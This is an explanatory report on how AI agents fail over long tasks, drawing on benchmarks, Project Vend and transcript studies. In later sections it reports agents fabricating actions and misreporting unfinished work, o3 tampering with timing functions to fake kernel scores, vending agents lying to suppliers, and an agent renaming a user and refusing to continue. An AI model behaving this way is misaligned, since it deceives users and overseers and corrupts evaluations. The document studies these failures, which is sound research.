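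Long inputs remained a problem for developers who didn't use the constraint. To send a file of code in JSON, the usual format for tool calls, a model has to mark every quotation mark, backslash and line break correctly, and OpenAI says errors become more likely over hundreds of lines. GPT-5 can send plain text instead. It scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified either way, which suggests that these errors were already rare in edits of ordinary size. Malformed calls are the only main kind of tool error that had clearly become rare by GPT-5, and much of that improvement came from the software around the models.

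A call can match the required format and still retrieve the wrong data. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to see last May's orders that arrived late, so the query should select orders whose delivery date is after the expected date. If the model writes "less than" instead of "greater than", the database returns the orders that arrived early.

Choosing the right tool was still an unsolved problem with o3. OpenAI warned developers that the model could make calls in the wrong order, for example by creating a file in a folder that did not exist yet, and recommended spelling out the order for routine jobs such as refunds. o3 could also pick the wrong tool when two descriptions overlapped, or invent calls when the list was long and vague. OpenAI considered setups with fewer than about 100 tools, and fewer than about 20 arguments per tool, to be within the range it had trained the model for.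 On a test of one search tool, a description that put the main rules first and gave examples scored 6% higher than one that buried the rules.

Albayaydh and colleagues describe a related failure in a test with incomplete instructions. When a request lacked a value the tool needed, models tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking the user. A booking system cannot distinguish an invented date from a real one. The review also covers the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, on which leading models chose single functions fairly well but did much worse when they had to keep track of several turns or decide whether to use a tool.

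Misreading a result is harder to measure, since the tool call itself may have been correct. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on simulated hacking before its release. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that the model sometimes mistook a tactical setback for a serious failure and changed its entire strategy. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI lists this misjudgment among the limitations that contributed to its failure on the hard challenges. An agent that abandons a good approach after one failed command may keep working for a long time without getting closer to the goal.

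An agent loses state when it loses track of what it has done or of the current situation. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of logs from long conversations, in which coding agents reread files, repeated calls that had already failed and wrote redundant summaries. The added text makes the important parts of the context harder to find.

GPT-5 was much better than o3 at finding earlier passages in a long conversation. OpenAI hid two identical requests in up to 128,000 tokens of similar conversation and asked for the reply to either the first or the second. GPT-5 scored 95.2% and o3 55.0%. On Graphwalks, in which a model has to follow links through a large network written out as text, GPT-5 scored 78.3% and o3 77.3%. GPT-5 was apparently better at retrieving an earlier passage but hardly any better at connecting many of them. An agent needs to do both to work out the current state of a database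 from fifty updates.

### Databases under written rules

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced along with pass^k, tests an agent as a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. At the end, the scorer compares the database with the correct one. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the agent has to leave the record unchanged, however politely it handles the conversation.

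OpenAI reported that o1's average success rate on a single attempt was 54.2% for the airline tasks and 73.5% for the retail tasks. GPT-4o's retail score had fallen by more than half when it had to complete each task in all eight attempts, but OpenAI did not publish the equivalent figure for o1.

The simulated customer can also cause failures, for instance by failing to make a request it was given. When OpenAI tested o3, it found that this happened more often in the shop. It ran some of the tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer because GPT-4.1 follows instructions much better than GPT-4o. A more competent customer can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed, so results with different customers shouldn't be ranked together.

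The successor, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025. It added a telecom company whose customers can do things themselves, such as change a setting on their phone, so the agent has to guide someone else's actions as well as take its own. OpenAI published these scores:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 74.0% | 34.0% |
| o3 | 64.8% | 80.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 81.1% | 96.7% |

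No model had scored above 49% on the telecom tasks when the test appeared two months earlier, and OpenAI used GPT-5's 96.7% as its main evidence that the model excelled at long-running tasks. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because GPT-5 was about level with o3 on the shop tasks and slightly behind it on the airline tasks.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. If a phone still has no signal, the agent can detect that its last step failed. But the airline's database accepts a forbidden refund, and the water company's database accepts the wrong pump rating, so in both cases the agent gets no sign of its mistake.

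Even at the telecom score of 96.7% per customer, an agent would serve eight randomly chosen customers all correctly only about 76% of the time. At the airline score of 62.6%, it would do so about 2% of the time. Unlike pass^8, this calculation uses eight different requests, so differences in their difficulty don't affect the result.

### Browsers and desktops

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released a preview of Operator, which ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA). OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. CUA receives screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and typing, so it can use programs that have no API.

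OpenAI tested its Computer-Using Agent on three benchmarks. WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps. WebArena uses copies of shops, forums and content-management systems that run on the tester's own machines. OSWorld covers whole operating systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* gives examples of the harder tasks.

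| Benchmark | Example | CUA |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Finish a grammar quiz on a dictionary's website and report the score | 87% |
| WebArena | Look up customer data in a sales system | 58.1% |
| OSWorld | Combine PDF files from several emails | 38.1% |

OpenAI says that most WebVoyager tasks are relatively simple, so CUA's 87% there doesn't show that live websites are easier than copies. People succeed on about 78% of WebArena's tasks and about 72% of OSWorld's. CUA was about 20 points behind them on WebArena's websites and much further behind on OSWorld's desktop tasks.

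The first agents on WebArena completed about 14% of tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues report a best result of 61.7%, from a specialised business system. Their review was published in July 2026, but that result is from 2025, and newer agents have probably exceeded it.

Small details of the screen affect these scores. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) says that OpenAI moved the dock, the strip of program icons, from the left side of the OSWorld desktop to the right because this improved performance, though a person would hardly notice the change. *OSWorld* (2024) reports that models struggled mainly with finding the right thing to click and knowing how particular programs work. An agent can often see a misplaced click in the next screenshot, which gives it a chance to recover, but it is less likely to notice that it has left one of five PDFs out of a combined file.

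CUA scored 38.1% on the original OSWorld. The test has changed since, so scores on OSWorld 2.0 can't show how much agents have improved on the original.

### Containers and simulators

SWE-bench Verified has the most complete series of OpenAI scores for work in a container. The agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and automatic tests check whether its fix works.

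| Model | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.3% |
| o1 | 48.9% |
| o3 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% |

The first two figures come from OpenAI's announcement of o1 for developers and the others from its launch of GPT-5, so differences in set-up may account for some of the rise. For GPT-5, OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 bugs because their reference solutions did not work reliably on its machines. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been about 71.5%. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking. The same prompt did not help o3, so GPT-5 may be better at acting on such advice.

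Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as building programs from source, configuring servers and training small models. Each task runs in its own container, and tests check the container's final state. An agent that correctly explains how to configure a server but never gets it running receives no credit. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, has a new set of 89 tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with those that developers reported on the original version for models from early and mid-2025.

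Few benchmarks are devoted to simulators. METR's suite includes one relevant task, a nine-minute repair of a molecular simulation's input files. METR's original curve implies that GPT-5 would succeed at a typical task of that length about 90% of the time, but this is an estimate from all its results, not its score on this task. As with the storm simulation, the agent has to judge whether the output makes physical sense, because a program can calculate the motion of the wrong molecules without crashing.

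### Many applications at once

TheAgentCompany, from December 2024, simulates a small software company with a code repository, a file store, a project tracker and a chat program in which language models play the colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at first, completing 24% of the 175 tasks, and the best agent in a later edition completed 30%. Some agents got stuck on a pop-up window that covered the file store. In one run, the agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to consult, so it renamed another user to match.

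MCPMark compares o3 and GPT-5 more directly. It has 127 tasks in GitHub, the note-taking app Notion, a PostgreSQL database, a web browser and a file system, and a program checks the final state after each task. Models needed about 17 tool calls per task on average.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in all of four |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | below 30% | below 15% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 52.6% | 33.9% |

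GPT-5's lead over o3 is much larger here than on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, which supports OpenAI's claim that it handles long sequences of tool calls better. GPT-5 was also reliable on about a third of the tasks, succeeding in all four attempts. If it had had a 52.6% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 8% of them. As on METR's longer tasks, it evidently completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

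Most MCPMark tasks stay within one of the five environments. Toolathlon, from October 2025, is closer to the water company's job, with 108 tasks across 32 applications and an average of about 20 turns per task. The best model at its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is newer than GPT-5 and completed 38.6% of the tasks. In late 2025, then, an agent was more likely to fail than succeed at an office job of about 20 turns across several programs. This result doesn't establish that moving between applications makes the tasks hard, because Toolathlon's tasks differ from MCPMark's in many other ways.

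More computing does not reliably solve the problem. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading models on a general test of agents, in which neither longer reasoning nor several attempts at each task consistently helped. The study attributes the second result to a "verification gap", because the agents could not tell which of their attempts had succeeded. The water company would have the same difficulty if three runs reported that the tank was safe and one reported that it overflowed. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer if those three had made mistakes that no tool detected.

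## Simulated businesses and games that run for thousands of steps

An agent fixing a bug can stop when the tests pass, but an agent running a shop has to keep reordering stock, so it continues until it breaks down or someone stops it. Researchers have used simulated businesses, a real shop and video games to study when agents stop acting sensibly and what happens just before.

### Running a vending machine

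In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson, who run the testing company Andon Labs, give an agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for ten days in a row. The agent can use email, search the web, check its bank balance and see a list of the goods in storage. For physical work, such as filling the slots, collecting the cash or changing a price, it has to instruct a second agent that stands in for a human helper.

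When the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about that company from the web. Goods arrive a few days after an order. Once a day, a program calculates each product's sales from its usual demand, reference price and price elasticity (how strongly demand reacts to price). If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% to $2.40 cuts sales by 30% to 7 cans. The program then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and range of products.

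The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock at wholesale price. Each model played five times, and one person played once.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67, when the session ended |
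| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Three of Sonnet's five runs made money. The other two must have ended between $476 and the original $500, so given its overall average, the profitable runs averaged nearly $3,400. In the best run, Sonnet tracked each product's daily sales and noticed that more people bought at weekends, which the human player had missed. But it still ordered new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage. o3-mini made less money but failed less often, and its four profitable runs averaged about $1,040.

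Five runs are too few to estimate how often either model fails. Two failures in five are compatible with a true failure rate from about 5% to 85%. The transcripts are more informative because they show how the failures developed.

### One run from first mistake to end

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong when Sonnet assumed that an order had already arrived. A wholesaler's confirmation email gives the delivery date, but the goods may arrive later that day, after the agent has started work in the morning. Sonnet told the helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported errors because the goods were not in storage. Checking again a few hours later would have solved the problem.

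Sonnet had also misread a rule. It believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It had enough money to pay the fee for months, but it acted as though the business were about to collapse:

- Message 190: it searches the web for emergency contacts.
- Message 193: it emails an "executive team" about a critical system failure.
- Message 245: it announces that the business will close.
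- Message 311: it finds that the $2 fee is still leaving its account and reports unauthorised charges.
- Message 359: it writes to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an automated theft.
- Message 391: the scaffold reminds it to continue, and it refuses on the grounds that "the business is dead".
- Message 411: it answers the next reminder with an imitation of a federal crime record, which lists $24 as stolen.
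- Message 430: it declares the business impossible under the laws of physics.
- Message 1,076: it sends an empty reply, and the run ends.

Most of these steps make some sense if the earlier ones were right. If the business had closed, a further charge would be suspicious. The daily fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but Sonnet treated the fee as suspicious instead of correcting its mistake. Nearly two-thirds of the run came after message 391, and the excerpts from that part show little besides reminders and refusals. Those refusals would soon have filled much of the history that the model reread before each reply. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, although Backlund and Petersson did not test for it.

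The score hardly reflects the collapse. An agent that stops using tools also stops the simulated calendar, so it presumably stops paying the fee. If this was the run that ended with $476, it still beat GPT-4o's average.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and then failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the problem and later began to describe its tool calls in prose instead of making them. For about 1,300 messages, it wrote that it was advancing to the next day, received the reminder, and wrote the same thing again. A scaffold that required a call at every turn might have prevented this. Constrained decoding, which guarantees that a call has the right format, would not have helped because o3-mini was not making any calls. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of fraud. It emailed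 him every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after giving up at message 245 and spending hundreds of messages complaining or telling stories about itself. Around message 1,000, it checked its inbox again and noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales. The information it needed had been available for a long time, but nothing in the scaffold directed the agent to it.

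### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents collapse when their history outgrows the space available. They capped the history at 30,000 tokens and, for nine models, compared the average day on which it filled up with the average day on which sales stopped.

| Model | History full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 51 | day 102 |
| o3-mini | day 52 | day 86 |
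| GPT-4o mini | day 57 | day 71 |
| GPT-4o | day 50 | day 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | day 9 | day 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | day 47 | day 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 33 | day 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 32 | day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 111 | day 25 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input alone can't explain the breakdowns.

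The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that a full history causes collapse either. An agent that moves through the calendar quickly reaches a later date before its history fills and before its sales stop, so pace alone could produce the correlation. Comparing individual runs would be more useful than comparing nine averages.

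The gaps between the dates better support Backlund and Petersson's view. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history had filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its history filled. They also tested GPT-4o mini with histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with longer ones. Controlled tests of context length have given mixed results, but a small memory does not seem to have been the main problem here. The model could have avoided the delivery mistake by checking the storage again, without recalling anything from much earlier.

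Agents could also stall with nothing obviously wrong. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day. The four main models made markedly fewer tool calls per day after about day 120.

### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested whether the simulation resembled a real business. For about a month in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the chat program Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without telling the model, played the wholesalers. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window.

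The shop lost money, mostly for reasons that *Vending-Bench* could not have revealed. The simulation modeled customers with a formula, but Anthropic's employees could haggle, and they talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. One employee made tungsten cubes popular, and the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius also passed up good opportunities, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

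Correcting Claudius had little lasting effect. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made no sense in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

On 31 March, Claudius broke down much as models had in the simulation. It referred to a conversation with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

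Claudius then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes describe a meeting, which never took place, where security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It went back to normal work only after inventing this explanation, although people had already told it the truth several times. Anthropic can't say what started the episode or why it ended.

Results improved in a second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes in a December follow-up. The shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, opened branches in New York and London, and largely eliminated its loss-making weeks. Anthropic regards forced procedures as one of the most effective changes, such as requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price. Claudius could also always see what it had paid for its stock. The experiment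 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models, from better tools, or from employees beginning to tire of asking for discounts.

According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents running a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom began with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. This was a deliberate attempt to break the system, so it is weak evidence about losses in an ordinary shop. Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent $100,000, a leased store in San Francisco and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

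### Pokémon

*Pokémon Red* and *Blue* are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player crosses a map of towns and caves, wins eight badges by defeating gym leaders, and then fights a final series of opponents. Most people need around 25 to 30 hours to finish. Losing a battle only sends the player back to a healing centre, so an agent can repeat a mistake until its computing budget runs out.

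| Model | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | three badges | about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | finished | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | finished | about 406 hours |
| o3 | finished | 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5 | finished | 6,470 steps |

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the model had won three badges in Pokémon Red. The earlier Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins. On a public stream that started the same week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about three days in Mt. Moon, an early cave, repeatedly walking over ground it had already covered.

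Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) discusses the Gemini runs, which Joel Zhang, an independent developer, streamed using a scaffold he built. Gemini can accept more than a million tokens, but once the history grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal and distinguishes finding a fact in a long text from using the text to decide what to do next. GPT-5 showed a similar gap in tests, improving on o3 much more at retrieving earlier passages than at connecting many of them.

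The Gemini report also describes how a false belief can persist in an agent's notes. In later remakes of the game, a player needs a cup of tea to get past certain guards. The original has no tea, but Gemini spent many hours looking for it. Its summaries and list of goals mentioned the tea, so the false belief remained after the scaffold cleared the older history.

Gemini had more help than Claude, so the table doesn't show that it was better at the game. Claude worked mainly from screenshots, with a simple memory and functions for pressing buttons. Zhang's scaffold read the game's internal data and gave Gemini a text description of the map, including which squares it could walk on. Gemini could also use separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Zhang was still changing the scaffold during the first run, which probably explains part of the improvement in the second.

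o3 and GPT-5 played in another developer's scaffold, which also supplied map data. The comparison between them is the closest in the table, and GPT-5 needed only about a third as many steps. But each figure comes from one playthrough, and a single long detour can add thousands of steps. The models had also read about the game in training, as the business with the tea shows, so a new employer's procedures would be harder for them to follow.

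### Mistakes that pass between agents

In the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage launched in April 2025, several models worked towards a common goal for weeks while the public watched. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000 in a month.

The chat let the agents divide up the work, but it also spread errors. While they were organising a live event, one agent mentioned a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and the group spent hours on it. A model working alone might have dropped the idea when it couldn't find a file, but in the chat the list looked like a colleague's work.

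The shop at Anthropic is a better-documented example. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager called Seymour Cash to set targets and control generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Some nights the manager and Claudius congratulated each other for hours in messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager, and attributes the two agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same model.

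A separate agent that designed clothing helped more, perhaps because its work did not overlap with Claudius's. Checking seems to help most when it brings in outside information. Requiring Claudius to look up prices improved its work, but having it ask a copy of itself for approval helped little.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs replaced its original test with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in late 2025. It runs for a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers now overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The changes are based partly on Andon Labs' real vending machines.

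OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5, struggled mainly because it trusted suppliers too much. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, the model once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can. An agent can make such errors of judgement without losing track of its business.

The latest scores, averaged over six runs, come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026.

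| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

The best models no longer slow down as the first ones did. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get good prices from suppliers, but they still miss much of the possible profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. Nobody has checked this estimate by playing the full year.

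A final balance can't show whether an agent made its money by staying organised, bargaining well or cheating. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending operations at several sites, adds separate measures for different parts of the work because final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. In one run from the September transcripts, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its first supplier had already refused. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

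## What transcripts of failed runs show

A final balance or a failed test can show that a run went wrong, but finding out how requires reading the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. METR read transcripts from GPT-4 and o1, the research lab Transluce read them from o3, and OpenAI read them from o3 and GPT-5, partly using other models to do the reading. In these transcripts, GPT-4 often got stuck repeating commands that had already failed, while o1 rarely did. The newer models' failures were often harder to notice, because the agent would stop too soon or report work it had not done.

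### From repeating to giving up

Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled failed runs on METR's tasks, 31 by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. They read each transcript and gave it one label.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

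The paper's appendix defines the categories and describes runs by several models, some of which illustrate them:

- Repeating failed actions. The agent keeps doing something that gets it nowhere, such as running a command that gives the same error every time. In a debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file, made many attempts to repair it and never understood the error.
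- Giving up early. The agent stops partway and submits either nonsense or a solution it has not checked. Often it submits before it has looked at all the code or information that the task requires.
- Wrong arithmetic or reasoning. One mistake at a crucial step ruins the run. When a task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o searched only among buildings completed in 1972.
- Poor plan or choice of tool. The plan could not have worked, or the chosen tools could not have carried it out. In a milder case, agents that had to open a file in an unknown text encoding guessed one encoding after another. A standard command called "file" would have identified it, but Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run it.

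The fall in repetition is probably real. If the two models were equally prone to it, samples of this size would differ this much only about 0.25% of the time. The rise in giving up early is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

The two samples are not directly comparable, however. o1 succeeded at more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. It also ran in Triframe, which generates six candidate actions at each step and so gives an agent more chances to escape a loop. GPT-4 ran in a simpler scaffold that carried out the single command the model proposed.

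The scaffold can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in the same simple scaffold as GPT-4 and also recovered from repeated mistakes. In one run, it added code in the wrong place, then tried several times to fix the file with a text-replacement command but got indentation errors and duplicated functions. It finally rewrote the whole file, which worked.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1 may have given up so often because the tasks were harder, or because of a quirk of the model. *PaperBench* gives some support to the second explanation, since o1's score there nearly doubled in a scaffold that did not let it stop, though that scaffold also changed the prompts. Either way, half of the failed runs in METR's sample ended because o1 submitted something too soon, not because it broke down after long work.

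Every model METR tested showed two weaknesses. Agents often could not tell whether a solution was right without something like a test or an answer checker. They also struggled to work out a hidden function when each probe of it was costly, which two of the hardest tasks for their length required.

Agents also rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented an unfamiliar web service. Even agents that succeeded usually began by guessing the service's addresses and opened the file only after an error. This works when a wrong guess produces an error, but none of the four mistakes in the pump example produced one.

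METR gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 real issues from its own codebase. One issue was to add simple comments to ten files. It took METR's staff less than five minutes, but the models never completed it in about 30 attempts. Contractors new to the code were slow because they did not know its tools and techniques, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

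### Reports of work that never happened

An agent that submits unchecked work may also claim to have checked it. In April 2025 Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, based on more than 1,000 conversations with the model. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations but repeatedly claimed to have run some. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have used a laptop of its own. Transluce found similar behaviour in o1 and o3-mini.

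These are fabricated actions, which a model says it took but did not. They differ from ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements about the world. A user can look up the year of a treaty, but checking whether a model ran a test requires the log of its tool calls, which someone who sees only the final answer doesn't have. The 71 transcripts can't be used to estimate how often models fabricate actions in everyday use, because Transluce was looking for untruthful behaviour.

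Transluce suggested that the training of OpenAI's reasoning models might be one cause. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct final answer gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't do a task, and doesn't penalize it for giving a false account of how it reached its answer.

Another proposed cause is that the models can't see their reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asks how the model arrived at a number in its previous answer, the model can only offer a plausible explanation. Running a program is a plausible one, because that is how people usually work out such numbers. A third possibility is that a model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may describe using one out of habit, even when it has none.

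Transluce offered its explanations as hypotheses. The false claims also appeared in o1 and o3-mini, which suggests that they were not peculiar to one early version of o3. But all three models were trained with reinforcement learning and had their earlier reasoning discarded, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning and counting its false claims again would test whether discarding it contributes. OpenAI compared runs with and without preserved reasoning on SWE-bench, but it measured how many bugs the model fixed, not whether the model described its work truthfully.

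According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported unfinished tasks as complete, or invented past experiences. OpenAI attributes some of this to deceptive text in the training data and some to reinforcement learning, in which a confident false answer can fool a fallible grader and earn a high reward. For GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for saying so. False reports became much rarer. Rewards therefore probably influence the behaviour, though GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways too, and a reward can suppress a behaviour that something else caused.

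### How often o3 and GPT-5 misreported

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The company compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in three situations it had deliberately made impossible and in conversations typical of real use.

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding job with an obstacle the agent can't remove, such as no network access | 47% | 17% |
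| Question that needs a web search, with the browsing tools disabled or returning errors | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations typical of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first three rows give the chance of a deceptive response once the task has become impossible. The browsing row may matter most to someone who delegates a long job, because tools sometimes fail during runs. In the test, o3 was more likely to mislead the user about a broken tool than to admit the problem.

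GPT-5 improved on o3 most in situations close to those OpenAI had used in training. The rates fell by 64% for coding, 82% for browsing and 90% for missing images, compared with 56% in ordinary conversations. Within the coding test, GPT-5's rate was lower than o3's for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions from outside OpenAI that a model should decline because they have no answer or lack necessary details, o3 declined 44% of the time when it should have and GPT-5 only 53%. Part of what GPT-5 learned therefore seems specific to the kinds of obstacle it was trained on.

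Such rates also depend heavily on the definition used. Apollo Research tests models for deception. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the rate of covert actions on an impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% when Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception. OpenAI's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is more reliable than either model's absolute rate, as long as OpenAI judged both models by the same standard.

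For the last row of the table, a second model read the hidden reasoning in a large set of conversations and flagged those it judged deceptive. On a separate set of examples, 81% of its flags were right and it caught 84% of the true cases. If deception was more common in those examples than in real use, a larger share of the real-use flags would be false alarms. The flagged cases range from trivial to serious. GPT-5 did worse in one category, leaving out sources when its instructions required them, but in many of those cases there was no relevant source to cite.

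Ordinary hallucination changed less steadily from o1 to GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 system card reports results on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about people.

| Test | Answers | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% |
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% |

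o3 got more answers right than o1 but also made up more. If the remaining questions are the ones a model declined to answer, o1 declined 37% of the questions about people and o3 only 8%. OpenAI's explanation is similar: o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more of both kinds. It could not say why.

On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-5 and 46% for a later version of o3. The gap was much larger on typical ChatGPT prompts when both models could browse. GPT-5's share of false claims was then 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. A language model graded the responses, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. An agent that looks facts up is evidently much safer than one that relies on memory, provided it reports failed searches honestly.

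### Cheating the scorer

Reward hacking can also produce a false report of success, but in this case the score itself is false. METR tested early versions of o3 before its release and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that o3 tried to exploit the scoring in about 1% of attempts.

The attempts were unevenly spread. In the RE-Bench problem of speeding up a kernel, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to overwrite the functions that measured time. Such a scorer reads the clock before and after the kernel runs, so if the agent makes the two readings almost equal, a slow kernel appears to finish almost instantly.

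Five in 24 is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 7% to 42%. METR gave these runs a score of zero, which can shorten a model's time horizon considerably. The implausible scores made the tampering easier to notice than it would have been if an agent had made its kernel look only twice as fast.

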